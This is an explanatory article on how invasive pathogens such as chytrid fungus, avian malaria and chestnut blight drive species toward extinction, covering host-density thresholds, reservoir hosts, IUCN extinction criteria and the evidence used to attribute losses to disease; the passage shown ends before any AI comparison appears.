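# Invasive pathogens as causes of extinction: chytrid fungus, avian malaria, chestnut blight and the comparison with self-replicating AI

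## What are invasive pathogens, and what counts as an extinction?

An invasive pathogen is a disease-causing organism that people have moved to a region where it spreads and harms native species. The population of the ʻakikiki, a small grey forest bird found only on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi, collapsed as mosquitoes carrying avian malaria moved up into the island's high forests. Biologists last saw a wild one on 29 August 2025 and now believe the species is extinct in the wild, according to Maui Now's *New research links avian malaria to loss of ʻakikiki in the wild* (2026).

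*Plasmodium relictum*, the parasite that causes avian malaria, is a single cell with no aims, and it gains nothing from a bird's death. It multiplies in the bird's blood, and the damage is a by-product. This is untargeted harm, meaning damage done by something that spreads or pursues another end without aiming to cause that damage. Whether a parasite can end a species this way depends largely on whether it has other hosts to live in, because a parasite needs living hosts and, with only one host species, would seem to run out of them before the species died out.

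### The vocabulary of infection

A pathogen is an organism or virus that causes disease, and a host is the living thing it infects. In Hawaii, *P. relictum* is the pathogen and the ʻakikiki was one of its hosts. A vector is an animal that carries a pathogen from one host to another. The vector of avian malaria in Hawaii is the southern house mosquito, *Culex quinquefasciatus*.

A reservoir host is a species, or a group of species, that keeps a pathogen in circulation and can pass it to more vulnerable species. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon et al., 2002) gives the example of rabies in Zimbabwe, which persists in domestic dogs and spreads from them to people. An incidental host is a species that a pathogen harms but does not need in order to persist. People are incidental hosts of the Lyme disease bacterium, which would vanish from the human population if ticks stopped bringing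 it from other animals.

Epidemiologists do not quite agree on which hosts belong to a pathogen's reservoir. Haydon and colleagues start from a "target population" that somebody wants to protect, and include every connected population that passes infection to it. Foot-and-mouth virus persists in African buffalo, but impala may carry it to cattle, so they count the impala too. Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, objected that this mixes incidental hosts with essential ones, and reserved "reservoir host" for hosts without which the pathogen would die out. The broader definition is more useful for protecting cattle, but the narrower one seems better for studying extinction, where the main question is whether the pathogen would persist without the declining species.

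It is still partly unclear which birds sustain avian malaria in Hawaii. Many researchers suppose that native birds are the main source of infection for mosquitoes, because they seem to carry more parasites in their blood than the few introduced species tested so far. But more than 50 introduced bird species live in the islands, and *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship* (2026) notes that malaria also circulates in communities made up entirely of introduced birds. In those places, the parasite can persist without the native species it kills. More generally, Haydon and colleagues observed that virtually all recent disease outbreaks in endangered wildlife came from pathogens that can also infect more abundant hosts.

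Three more terms describe what happens inside the host. Virulence is how much damage an infection does, and researchers often measure it as the share of infected hosts that die. The ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet bird that, like the ʻakikiki, is a Hawaiian honeycreeper, has a 90% chance of dying after one bite from an infected mosquito, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Saving Kauaʻi Forest Birds*. Resistance is a host's ability to prevent or limit infection, as when antimicrobial substances in a frog's skin stop a fungus from taking hold. Tolerance is a host's ability to survive an infection without reducing it. The standard example is simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, which multiplies freely in both macaques and sooty mangabeys, but the mangabeys stay healthy while the macaques develop AIDS.

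Råberg (2014), in *How to Live with the Enemy*, separates these ideas with a graph of host health against infection intensity, meaning the number of parasites in one host. If the relationship is a straight line, then

damage = infection intensity × damage per parasite.

Resistance lowers the intensity, or number of parasites in a host, and tolerance lowers the damage per parasite. If a host has 1,000 parasites and each reduces its health by 0.05 units, it loses 50 units. Halving either number reduces the loss to 25. The parasite's genes also affect both numbers, so virulence always depends on both the pathogen and the host. The same microbe can be harmless in one species and lethal in another.

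Which defence a host evolves affects other species nearby. Resistance tends to make a pathogen rarer, while tolerance tends to make it more common because infected hosts survive and keep carrying it. A tolerant population that looks healthy can then be a lasting source of infection for a neighbouring species with no defence.

### Why newly exposed hosts suffer most

When a pathogen and a host have lived together for many generations, hosts with weak defences have left fewer offspring and better defences have spread. A population that has never met the pathogen has not gone through this selection. It may even have lost defences its ancestors had if, as biologists often assume, resistance takes resources to maintain. When the pathogen arrives, few individuals may carry genes that help, and in a small population none may.

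The honeycreepers are one of the clearest cases of hosts made vulnerable by having no evolutionary history with a pathogen. Neddermeyer, Cassin-Sackett and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Resistance to Avian Malaria Infection in an Endemic Hawaiian Honeycreeper* that most of the world's birds manage malaria infections with limited effect on their numbers. The honeycreepers, however, evolved for about seven million years without blood parasites. The mangabeys fit the same explanation because they have a long history with their virus and tolerate it.

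This tendency has exceptions. Rabies still kills dogs after thousands of years of infecting them, and Haydon and colleagues warn against assuming that a pathogen does no harm in its reservoir. The historical record must also overstate how often introduced microbes cause disaster, because a microbe that reaches a new continent and makes nothing ill will probably go unnoticed.

Oceans and mountain ranges used to keep most of these pairs apart. Trade and travel now carry live animals, plants and soil across these barriers in days, often with a pathogen inside a host that tolerates it without symptoms. Some diseases need more than one introduction. Mosquitoes, which transmit avian malaria, reached Hawaii in the early 1800s, but the parasite that causes it, *P. relictum*, was accidentally introduced only in the early twentieth century, according to *Avian malaria and the overlooked metabolic pathways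 underlying mosquito–Plasmodium interactions*.

### From decline to extinction

Accounts of epidemics often treat very different outcomes as the same. A decline is a fall in a species' numbers, and it can be severe even while the species still occupies its whole range. Local loss means that a species has disappeared from one place but survives in another. Assessors who compile a list for a single country or region can classify a species lost there as Regionally Extinct, according to the *IUCN Red List* page from NECCA, the Greek nature agency.

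Functional extinction is a looser term with at least two meanings. Ecologists use it for a species that survives but is too rare or too stunted to play its former role in its ecosystem. The American chestnut still sprouts from old roots in large numbers, but blight usually kills the sprouts before they become canopy trees. Conservation workers in Hawaii use the term for something closer to a minimum population size. Lisa Crampton, who leads the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project, told The Garden Island, a Kauaʻi newspaper, that the threshold was 10 females, below which the ʻakikiki could not recover on its own. The chestnut is far too numerous to be functionally extinct by that measure, but it is in the ecologists' sense, which is more useful for a forest tree.

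The formal categories come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which had assessed 172,620 species by 2025. IUCN (2024) classes a species as Extinct when "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", and as Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in captivity, in cultivation or as a naturalised population well outside its past range. Such survival can be precarious. In August 2026 there were 29 ʻakikiki in captivity worldwide, after 18 had died of an unexplained illness that was not malaria, according to Maui News' *Probe continues into endangered ‘akikiki deaths* (2026).

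For both categories, assessors may presume the loss once exhaustive surveys have found no individuals. The surveys must cover all known or expected habitat across the historic range, at the right times of day and year, and over a period that suits the species' life cycle.

Just below these stands Critically Endangered, for species facing an extremely high risk of extinction in the wild. A species qualifies by meeting any one of five criteria:

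- A: its population has fallen by at least 80% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. (The bar is 90% if the causes are understood, reversible and over.)
- B: its range covers less than 100 square kilometres, or the area it actually occupies within that range is under 10. It must also show two warning signs, such as continuing decline and confinement to a single location.
- C: fewer than 250 mature individuals remain and the number is still falling.
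- D: fewer than 50 mature individuals remain.
- E: a quantitative model gives at least a 50% chance of extinction in the wild within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, up to a limit of 100 years.

Endangered and Vulnerable use the same five criteria with looser thresholds. IUCN has not changed the categories and criteria since 2001 (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues 2026, *Three decades of classifying threatened species*), though it has revised the guidance on applying them many times.

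The Red List criteria detect symptoms of endangerment, not its causes, so a species can qualify as threatened even when nobody knows what is killing it. A Red List category, even Extinct, is therefore no evidence that disease was responsible. In Hawaii, about two-thirds of some 108 endemic land bird species are extinct, and *A historical Hawaiian Avipoxvirus genome reconstructed from an 1898 museum specimen* lists habitat loss and introduced predators among the likely causes, alongside malaria and avian pox.

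### Why a declaration takes years

Nobody can know that an individual they see die is the last of its species, so assessors have to infer extinction from failed searches. The Cebu flowerpecker, a small Philippine bird, was found again in 1992 after 86 years without a record, long after ornithologists had presumed it extinct. Conservationists call it the Romeo error when people wrongly believe a species is extinct and withdraw the protection and money that might have saved it.

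IUCN has added two ways to handle uncertainty about whether a species is extinct. In 2008 it introduced the tag "Possibly Extinct" for Critically Endangered species that are probably extinct, and in 2019 it introduced two models that estimate the probability that a species is extinct. The *Red List Guidelines* of 2019 describe both.

The threats model multiplies two probabilities estimated by experts, the probability that the threats were severe and long-lasting enough to kill off a local population and the probability that they operated over the species' entire range. If the experts estimate these at 0.95 and 0.93, the result is 0.88. For a disease, the second probability is likely to be harder to estimate, because survivors could remain in a single cold or isolated refuge that the pathogen never reached.

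The other model works from past records and later searches. For each search, assessors estimate the share of the habitat covered, the chance of recording the species there if it was present, and the chance of identifying it correctly. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. One search would then find a surviving species with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, and would miss it with probability 0.73. If the searches are independent, ten in a row would all miss it with probability 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. Since the model takes at most one entry per year, that means ten years of looking. Searching the entire habitat each time would bring the wait down to about four. (The model also weighs how reliable the old sightings were, so the 4% is only one ingredient of the final figure.)

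IUCN recommends listing a species as Extinct when both models give a probability of extinction of at least 0.9, and as Possibly Extinct when the lower of the two falls between 0.5 and 0.9. Assessors can depart from these guidelines. There is no rule that a species counts as extinct after 50 years without a sighting, although many people believe there is. *What happens when a lost bird is lost forever?* (Foster, 2025) reports scores of 0.941 and 0.984 for the ʻōʻū, another honeycreeper. The bird's last confirmed sighting was in 1989, and it was declared extinct in 2024.

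Waiting to declare a species extinct also causes problems. One conservationist told Foster that a late announcement is "like reporting a murder that happened decades ago". A more serious problem for the study of epidemics is that a count of species formally listed as Extinct will be too low, especially for recent losses. IUCN therefore advises adding up the probabilities that each species is extinct. Where too few species in the group have their own estimates, the default is 0.95 for a species listed as Extinct and 0.70 for one listed as Possibly Extinct. With these defaults, ten Extinct and twenty Possibly Extinct species would make 23.5 expected extinctions, compared with 10 if only the Extinct species are counted and 30 if both groups are. Two researchers can therefore publish very different totals for the same epidemic even if they agree on the status of every species.

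### The main diseases

Most of the cases that biologists cite involve five invasive pathogens. Four are fungi, and the fifth, avian malaria, is the only one that depends on a vector. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd) and its relative *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* (Bsal) both cause chytridiomycosis, a skin disease of amphibians. White-nose syndrome is named after the pale fungus that grows on the muzzles and wings of hibernating bats.

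| Pathogen | Main hosts | Means of spread | Region invaded | Worst outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bd | Frogs and toads | Swimming spores and skin contact; trade in live amphibians | The Americas, Australia, parts of Europe | Extinctions, in disputed numbers |
| Bsal | Salamanders and newts | Spores in water and soil, skin contact; probably the pet trade | Europe | Near-total loss of some local fire salamander populations; no known extinction |
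| *Plasmodium relictum* (avian malaria) | Birds, above all Hawaiian honeycreepers | Bites of the southern house mosquito | Hawaii | Contributed to several extinctions; ʻakikiki believed extinct in the wild |
| *Cryphonectria parasitica* (chestnut blight) | American and European chestnut | Spores on wind, rain and animals; trade in live trees | Eastern North America, Europe | Functional extinction of the American chestnut |
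| *Pseudogymnoascus destructans* (white-nose syndrome) | Hibernating bats | Contact with infected bats and cave surfaces; possibly cavers' gear | North America | Declines above 90% in several species; no known extinction |

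## How can a pathogen destroy the hosts it depends on?

*Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) reviewed the theory of how disease causes extinction and compared it with studies of real populations. The simplest mathematical models predict that a pathogen will always die out before its host if it infects only one species and spreads more slowly as that species gets rarer. Each death leaves fewer hosts to infect, until most sick animals die or recover before they infect a healthy one. The disease then disappears while some hosts are still alive.

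Yet disease has contributed to extinctions, so at least one assumption in these models must sometimes fail in nature. Writing out the model makes it easier to see which ones can fail.

### The host-density threshold

The model divides a population of N hosts into S susceptible hosts, which can catch the infection, and I infected hosts, which can pass it on. Hosts leave the infected group at a removal rate r, either by dying or by recovering and becoming immune.

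Deredec and Courchamp (2003), in *Extinction thresholds in host–parasite dynamics*, break transmission into four parts: the number of infected hosts, how many others each one meets in a given time, what share of those are susceptible, and how often a meeting passes on the infection. The classic assumption, which comes from chemistry, is that animals mix like molecules in a gas. Doubling the number of animals in a fixed area then doubles the number that each one meets. Under this assumption the four parts reduce to βSI, where β, the transmission coefficient, is the rate at which one infected host infects any particular susceptible host. The number of infected hosts changes at the rate

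change in I = βSI − rI.

This is density-dependent transmission: the more closely hosts are packed, the more of them each infected host infects.

The infection spreads if new infections outnumber removals, which means that βS must be larger than r. When the pathogen first arrives, almost every host is susceptible, so S is nearly equal to N. One infected host then infects βN others per month and stays infectious for an average of 1/r months. Multiplying the two gives R0, the average number of new infections caused by one infected host in a population with no immunity:

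R0 = βN / r.

An infection can spread only if R0 is above 1. Setting R0 equal to 1 and solving for N gives the host-density threshold, below which a pathogen infects too few new hosts to persist:

threshold = r / β.

Kermack and McKendrick, two founders of mathematical epidemiology, introduced the idea of this threshold in 1927. Suppose β is 0.001 per host per month and r is 0.5 per month. An infected host then stays infectious for two months on average, and the threshold is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500 hosts. In a population of 2,000, the first infected host infects an average of two others a month, or four in total, and the disease spreads. The outbreak dies away in a population of 400, where the first infected host infects an average of 0.8 others in total.

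A deadlier disease can therefore be less dangerous to the species as a whole. A pathogen that kills quickly has a high removal rate, which raises the threshold population density it needs to persist. By contrast, immunodeficiency viruses pass between hosts inefficiently, but infected hosts live for a long time, so according to Deredec and Courchamp these viruses may persist even where hosts are fairly sparse.

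A pathogen also has a harder time persisting for years than causing a single epidemic. Few susceptible hosts remain after an epidemic, so the infection survives only if births supply new ones fast enough. In a small community, it often dies out between epidemics. Deredec and Courchamp cite an estimate that measles needs a community of around 250,000 people to persist.

All of this seems reassuring for the host, but the decline does not stop neatly at the threshold. When the number of susceptible hosts in the example falls to 500, many others are still infected, and they go on infecting more. If every infection is fatal and there are no births during the epidemic, the number of survivors satisfies

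ln(starting number / survivors) = (starting number − survivors) / threshold.

With 2,000 hosts at the start, about 40 survive. With 5,000 hosts in the same area, R0 is 10 and the equation gives 0.2 survivors, which probably means none. The prediction that the parasite always dies out first therefore comes partly from treating animals as infinitely divisible. The calculation exaggerates the danger, because real populations are patchier than the equation assumes and some hosts usually escape exposure or resist infection. But it shows that a threshold can exist without saving the population.

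### When rarity gives no protection

The threshold rests on the assumption that hosts make fewer infectious contacts as they become rarer. This is a poor assumption for some infections, such as sexually transmitted ones, because an animal's number of sexual partners depends more on its species' mating system than on how many animals live nearby. Modellers often treat vector-borne diseases such as avian malaria similarly, assuming that each host receives a roughly constant number of bites.

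In these cases transmission depends on the share of hosts that carry the infection. Epidemiologists call it frequency-dependent transmission and write it as βSI/N, where β is now the number of potentially infecting contacts that each host has per month. In a population with no immunity S equals N, the two cancel, and

R0 = β / r.

Population size no longer appears in the formula. If β is 1 per month and r is 0.5, R0 is 2 whether there are 10,000 hosts or 50. This is why *Integrating social behaviour, demography and disease dynamics in network models*, a review of how animals' social contacts affect epidemics, says frequency-dependent transmission raises the risk of extinction.

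Frequency-dependent transmission can drive a host extinct, but only if deaths from the disease outpace births. *Do fatal infectious diseases eradicate host species?*, a mathematical study of different transmission formulas, found that under this kind of transmission the host dies out at some combinations of rates and survives at others.

The best-studied test is a contagious cancer of the Tasmanian devil. The tumour cells themselves are the infection, and they probably pass between devils through bites during mating or fights over food. The cancer began in a single female devil, so it is not an invasive pathogen, but it is useful for testing the theory because it has no known reservoir. If devils died out, the only likely explanations would be the way the cancer spreads and the problems of small populations.

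When McCallum and Jones wrote *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006), nobody knew how the cancer's transmission depended on population density. They saw some cause for optimism if transmission was density-dependent, but thought frequency-dependent transmission was more likely because biting is closely associated with sex in Tasmanian devils. They also knew of no case in which a pathogen confined to one host species had driven that species to extinction.

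Three years later, McCallum, Jones and colleagues published field data in *Transmission dynamics of Tasmanian devil facial tumor disease may lead to disease-induced extinction* (2009). They trapped, marked and recaptured devils at six sites, estimated how quickly the disease had spread, and built a model with both forms of transmission. At one site the disease had cut the population by up to 90% over 12 years, yet more than half of the two- to three-year-olds still had tumours. If transmission had been proportional to density, each diseased devil there would have infected others at only about a tenth of the original rate, and the disease should have been fading. The data fitted frequency-dependent but not density-dependent transmission. Earlier work had extrapolated the decline to extinction in the wild within 25 to 30 years, and the new results made that seem more plausible.

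*The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tasmanian devils persist even though a nearly 100% lethal transmissible cancer has spread through most of their range. Several models based on long-term monitoring now indicate that extinction is unlikely, according to *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, though nobody knows how well devils can persist at much lower density. Researchers also disagree about why devils have survived. A 2020 study used tumour genomes to argue that the cancer's reproduction number had fallen to one, meaning that each case now led to only one more. *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism* (Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison, 2024) found errors in that study's list of mutations and flaws in its methods, and concluded that the data could not support the claim.

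One possible explanation is that no infection remains frequency-dependent at very low densities. Deredec and Courchamp describe the two kinds of transmission as the ends of a continuum. In a crowded population, an animal already has as many contacts as it can have, so losing some neighbours doesn't reduce them. In a very sparse one, it may struggle to find others to mate with or bite, so its contacts fall with density. A threshold that was not apparent at high density could then appear at low density. Frequency-dependent transmission therefore seems able to carry a decline much further than the simplest theory allows, but the evidence from the devils does not show that it can cause extinction on its own.

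### Other hosts to live in

A pathogen with a reservoir host does not need the declining species. McCallum (2012), in *Disease and the dynamics of extinction*, compares the devils' cancer with amphibian chytridiomycosis, whose fungus infects many host species but is highly pathogenic only to some populations of some species. The hardier hosts act as its reservoir. The reservoir may even include another life stage of the same species, since tadpoles can carry the fungus in their mouthparts.

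The mathematics changes completely. Suppose that a reservoir exposes each member of a vulnerable species to a constant rate of infection, whatever the size of the vulnerable population. If the population would otherwise grow at a rate g, the infection rate is h, and a share m of infections are fatal, then

change in N = (g − hm) × N.

This formula has no threshold. The population grows if g is larger than hm and shrinks towards zero if it is smaller. Take a population of 10,000 with natural growth of 10% a year, a yearly infection risk of about 30% (treated as a continuous rate of 0.3) and a death rate of 90% among the infected. The net rate is 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.17 per year. The population halves about every four years, and the time it takes to fall to one animal is

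ln(10,000) / 0.17 = 54 years.

After about 18 years the host population falls below 500, the number at which the pathogen in the earlier example would have begun to die out. Here the decline continues as before, because the infections come from another species.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the infection rate were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the population would grow by about 1% a year despite the reservoir. Assuming constant natural growth is also pessimistic, because survivors of a crash may have more food and space and so breed faster. *Avian Cholera, a Threat to the Viability of an Arctic Seabird Colony?*, a study of a bacterial disease in nesting eider ducks, notes that its forecasts left out this kind of rebound, though the researchers thought the effect was probably weak in their colony. In the example, survivors would have to raise their growth rate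 from 10% to 27% a year to keep the population stable.

Most of the well-known cases involve a reservoir. McCallum, Jones and colleagues list Ebola virus in western gorillas, rabies in Ethiopian wolves and African wild dogs, chytrid fungus in frogs, and avian malaria and birdpox in Hawaii. People often supply the reservoir as well as the pathogen. For instance, *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) identifies domestic and feral dogs as a primary driver of canine distemper outbreaks among lions in the Serengeti, although wild species may also be involved.

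### Survival outside a host

Some pathogens can survive outside a host in soil, water or the walls of a cave. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome persists in the caves where bats hibernate, so a bat can pick it up without meeting an infected bat. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan conclude that its transmission does not depend strongly on the number of bats. Bd can also spread without contact between hosts because its spores swim. McCallum and colleagues note that many fungi have infective stages that last a long time in the environment, which may partly explain why fungi are so prominent among the pathogens that threaten wildlife.

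If a pathogen survives outside its host for a limited time, the effect is similar to a longer infectious period. In the threshold example, suppose the material left behind by each infected host keeps causing infections at the same rate, so the average infectious period rises from 2 months to 20. The removal rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per month, and the threshold falls from 500 hosts to 50. The pathogen would still die out eventually, but the host population might be tiny by then. If a pathogen can last for many years without a host, or grow on dead material, the environment works much like a reservoir species, and the host may die out before the pathogen does.

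### Small populations

A disease can also die out after leaving a few survivors, and the host may still go extinct. A bad breeding season or a run of accidental deaths makes little difference to a population of thousands, but it can wipe out a population of five. There is also a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same sex. With few other mates available, relatives breed with each other, and inbreeding then reduces survival and fertility.

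Some species also reproduce or survive less well when they are rare, which ecologists call an Allee effect. Deredec and Courchamp give three main causes: individuals fail to find mates (or plants fail to receive pollen), too few remain to alter their habitat in ways they need, or groups become too small to hunt or defend themselves well. If the effect is strong enough, births fall below deaths once the population drops under a certain size, and the population keeps shrinking even without further infection.

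The host therefore also has a threshold, and Deredec and Courchamp argue that the outcome depends on which threshold the falling population reaches first. A host population that can recover from 100 individuals should survive if the disease dies out at 500 hosts, but is probably doomed if the disease persists down to 50. This rule is useful for a slow decline but may fail in a fast epidemic. In the earlier calculation, the pathogen's threshold was 500 and only 40 of 2,000 hosts survived, so a host that needed 100 to recover would have been lost even though its threshold was lower than the pathogen's. Deredec and Courchamp add that the population may be closer to its limit than a census suggests, because the count includes animals too ill to breed.

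A pathogen can more easily wipe out a population that other threats have already reduced. Clearing a forest, for example, may shrink a population while raising its density, because the survivors crowd into the remaining patches. By the threshold argument, such a population is easier to infect, and it has fewer individuals to lose. Island species often start with small populations, which is one reason McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan give for the many disease-related extinctions on islands. The extreme case is *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail. Other causes had already eliminated it from the wild when a microscopic parasite killed the last known individuals, in a colony at London Zoo.

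Theory offers several ways for a disease to drive a species extinct, and de Castro and Bolker checked which ones field researchers report. Empirical studies most often cited small population size before the epidemic and the presence of reservoirs. That agrees with the cases above, but citation counts do not measure how much each mechanism contributed. Researchers can fairly easily establish that a population was small or that a second species carries the pathogen. Finding out how transmission changes with density took years of trapping in the devils' case, and it may be impossible for a species that is already extinct. Frequency-dependent transmission could well be more important than the published cases suggest, particularly in combination with a reservoir or a small population.

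### Why pathogens need not become milder

Natural selection won't necessarily stop a pathogen from killing all its hosts, even though the pathogen would destroy its own habitat by doing so. Selection acts on differences between strains of the pathogen. A strain becomes more common if it causes more new infections than its rivals do, regardless of whether the host population collapses decades later.

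A mild strain does have an advantage, since a host that lives longer can infect others for longer. If virulence had no other effect, selection would keep reducing it. But a strain that multiplies faster inside its host may be both more infectious and more damaging. Biologists call this the trade-off hypothesis, and the formula for R0 shows how it works. Let v be the extra death rate that the infection causes and let u be the rate at which infected hosts recover or die of other causes. Then

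R0 = β(v) × N / (u + v).

Raising v increases the bottom of the fraction, because hosts die sooner. It may also increase β, the transmission coefficient, on the top. The strain with the highest R0 tends to win in the long run, and that strain may have intermediate or even high virulence. Three invented strains illustrate the point:

| Strain | Months infectious | New infections per month | Total new infections |
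|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Severe | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The intermediate strain spreads best, although it kills much faster than the mild one. The mild strain keeps more hosts alive, but the intermediate strain can infect those hosts too. Early in an epidemic, when susceptible hosts are plentiful, even the severe strain may do well because it infects new hosts sooner.

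The Tasmanian devils' cancer was still nearly 100% lethal almost three decades after its discovery, even though it depends entirely on devils and so should be under as much evolutionary pressure as any pathogen to spare its host. A devil with a visible tumour typically lives for up to six months, which is apparently long enough to spread the cancer by biting several others.

For a pathogen with a reservoir, even this weak pressure can be missing. Suppose two strains spread equally well in the reservoir host, but one kills 10% of the vulnerable species and the other kills 90%. If the vulnerable species is a true incidental host, meaning it passes on no infections, its deaths don't lower the R0 of either strain, so selection cannot favour the milder one. The lethal strain may still become rarer by chance, or because of an unrelated change that helps the pathogen in its main host. In practice,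 many vulnerable species pass on some infections. Hawaiian native birds, for example, may infect many of the mosquitoes that bite them, so their deaths may reduce the malaria parasite's spread.

The harm a pathogen does can also change without any evolution. *Pasteurella multocida*, a bacterium that usually lives in saiga antelopes without causing symptoms, has killed up to 60% of the species in a single episode of unusually hot and humid weather.

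Improvement is more likely to come from the host, because hosts that die of disease leave fewer copies of their genes. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan report rapid evolution in devils at genes related to disease resistance, and they expect some species to recover as resistance or tolerance spreads. Whether that happens in time depends on how many animals carry helpful genes and how quickly they breed. In the reservoir example, the share of infections that kill would have to fall from 90% to about 33% before the population stopped shrinking. Meanwhile, the number of survivors on which selection could act would be halving every four years.

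When McCallum reviewed the subject in 2012, the only way to manage either chytridiomycosis or the Tasmanian devils' cancer was to try to isolate some animals from it while researchers looked for ways to speed up the evolution of resistance or tolerance. Releasing animals into a diseased population can also slow that evolution, so McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan advise conservationists to make sure that their releases do not hold back the spread of resistance.

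## How is an extinction traced to disease, and how often has it been?

Theory can show that a disease could drive a species extinct, but researchers need evidence from the species itself to show that it did, and most of that evidence has usually decomposed by the time anyone looks. In *The Decline of the Sharp-Snouted Day Frog (Taudactylus acutirostris)*, Schloegel, Hero and colleagues (2006) set out two requirements: counts of the last surviving population and post-mortem examinations of some of its members, though biologists seldom have both.

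Sometimes biologists discover a pathogen only after its host has gone extinct. They last saw Australia's southern day frog in 1979 and its southern gastric-brooding frog in 1982, but did not identify the chytrid fungus Bd until the 1990s, so nobody could have tested either species for it before the frogs disappeared. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that Bd contributed to both losses but cannot confirm it.

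Other threats often act at the same time as disease. A black rat that carries a new parasite to an island can also eat the native animals' young or compete with them for food. Because the rat and the parasite arrive together, timing alone cannot separate their effects. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, consider it almost always problematic to attribute an extinction to a single cause.

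The meaning of "extinction by infection" also matters, because Schloegel and colleagues use the phrase for very different cases. They apply it to a species if a pathogen caused most of its populations to decline, if a pathogen killed the last remaining group after something else had removed the others, or even if a pathogen killed only the last individual. Ecologists call whatever reduced the species to a few survivors the ultimate cause and whatever killed those survivors the proximate cause, and a disease can be either or both.

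### Koch's postulates

The classic standard for proving that a microbe causes a disease comes from the German bacteriologist Robert Koch, who worked in the late nineteenth century. In their usual form, Koch's postulates have four steps:

1. Find the microbe in every individual that has the disease, and not in healthy ones.
2. Isolate it from a sick individual and grow it in pure culture.
3. Introduce the culture into a healthy host and produce the same disease.
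4. Recover the same microbe from that host.

The third step is impossible for an extinct species because no healthy hosts remain. MacPhee and Greenwood point out that the second step is also impossible if the pathogen died out with its host. They mention the 1918 influenza virus as a partial solution. Researchers rebuilt it from genetic sequences in the remains of people thought to have died of it. This gave them a virus to study but did not formally meet the postulates, because they had not isolated live virus from the tissue.

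Researchers can infect a living relative of the lost species instead, but relatives may react very differently. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome has killed millions of little brown bats in North America, while the closely related *Myotis myotis* in Europe carries the same fungus with no increase in deaths. A biologist who could test only the European bat would have concluded that the fungus was harmless.

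The postulates are also limited to showing that a microbe makes an individual ill. A species can lose many individuals to a disease every year and still replace them, so tracing an extinction to disease requires separate evidence that deaths from the disease outpaced births across the species' whole range.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, roughly by how many rival explanations each one can rule out.

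| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Disease is a plausible cause | Whether anyone has found the pathogen in the species |
| Timing and geography | Losses followed the pathogen's arrival, or match its range | Whether another threat arrived at the same time |
| Infected museum specimens | The species caught the pathogen | Whether the infection was new, or did any harm |
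| Sampling before and after arrival | The infection was new when the decline began | Whether it killed enough hosts to matter |
| Post-mortem findings | The pathogen killed the individuals examined | Whether it also killed those elsewhere |
| Infection experiments | The pathogen can kill healthy hosts | Whether it did so in the wild, and in the lost species |

Expert judgement in the Red List is weaker evidence of disease than the list's authority might suggest. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, read the full entries for 421 amphibians that the 2010 Red List described as threatened by chytridiomycosis or its fungus, Bd. Researchers had found the fungus and confirmed that it caused disease in only about 15% of these species. Because some entries were several years old, Heard, Smith and Ripp also searched the scientific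 literature on 123 critically endangered species from the unconfirmed group. They found reports of infection in ten and of disease in five. Assessors had mostly listed the threat as a precaution, which is sensible for conservation, but counting those entries as diagnoses would overstate the number of confirmed cases.

Seemingly clear patterns of timing and geography can mislead. A cancer-causing retrovirus is common in koalas in northern Australia and rarer towards the south, so researchers first thought it had entered in the north within the last 200 years and was still spreading. Museum skins then showed that it was already widespread in the north by the late 1800s and that it evolves very slowly. MacPhee and Greenwood conclude that it had probably been causing disease in koalas for much longer.

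Tests of museum specimens can also miss a pathogen. DNA breaks down after death, and a skin contains much less of a pathogen's DNA than of the animal's, so a negative result may only mean that the traces are gone. Traces of viruses whose genes are made of RNA are the least likely to survive. Captive thylacines, marsupial predators also known as Tasmanian tigers, had outbreaks of an illness resembling distemper before the species disappeared. But distemper viruses are RNA viruses, and MacPhee and Greenwood doubt that any trace would remain in skin or bone.

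The best cases combine several kinds of evidence, because no single kind is enough. The sharp-snouted day frog, which lived along rainforest streams in Queensland, is probably the best example from the wild. It began to disappear from the south of its range in the 1980s. Along one 100-metre stretch of stream, researchers counted 48 calling males in 1989 but found only one adult and several tadpoles in 1990. When the population at a site called Big Tableland crashed in 1993, a team sent sick and dead frogs to a laboratory for same-day post-mortems. Tests for bacteria and viruses found nothing, and the only pathogen was an unfamiliar fungus in the skin, later identified as Bd. Tadpoles collected during the crash looked healthy, but those that became frogs at Melbourne's zoo died, probably of the same disease. A transmission experiment then confirmed that the fungus could kill a high proportion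 of the frogs it infected.

Schloegel and colleagues also considered causes other than disease. People had mined the Big Tableland area since 1887 and logged it until 1963, yet the frog was at its densest there in 1991 and 1992. Earlier fieldwork in the region had found no sign that drought, floods or poor water quality was responsible. Searches of the species' known sites up to 2004 found only two more individuals. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody examined dead frogs from the other sites, so Schloegel and colleagues could not say with certainty that chytridiomycosis wiped out the species across its whole range.

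### The Christmas Island rats

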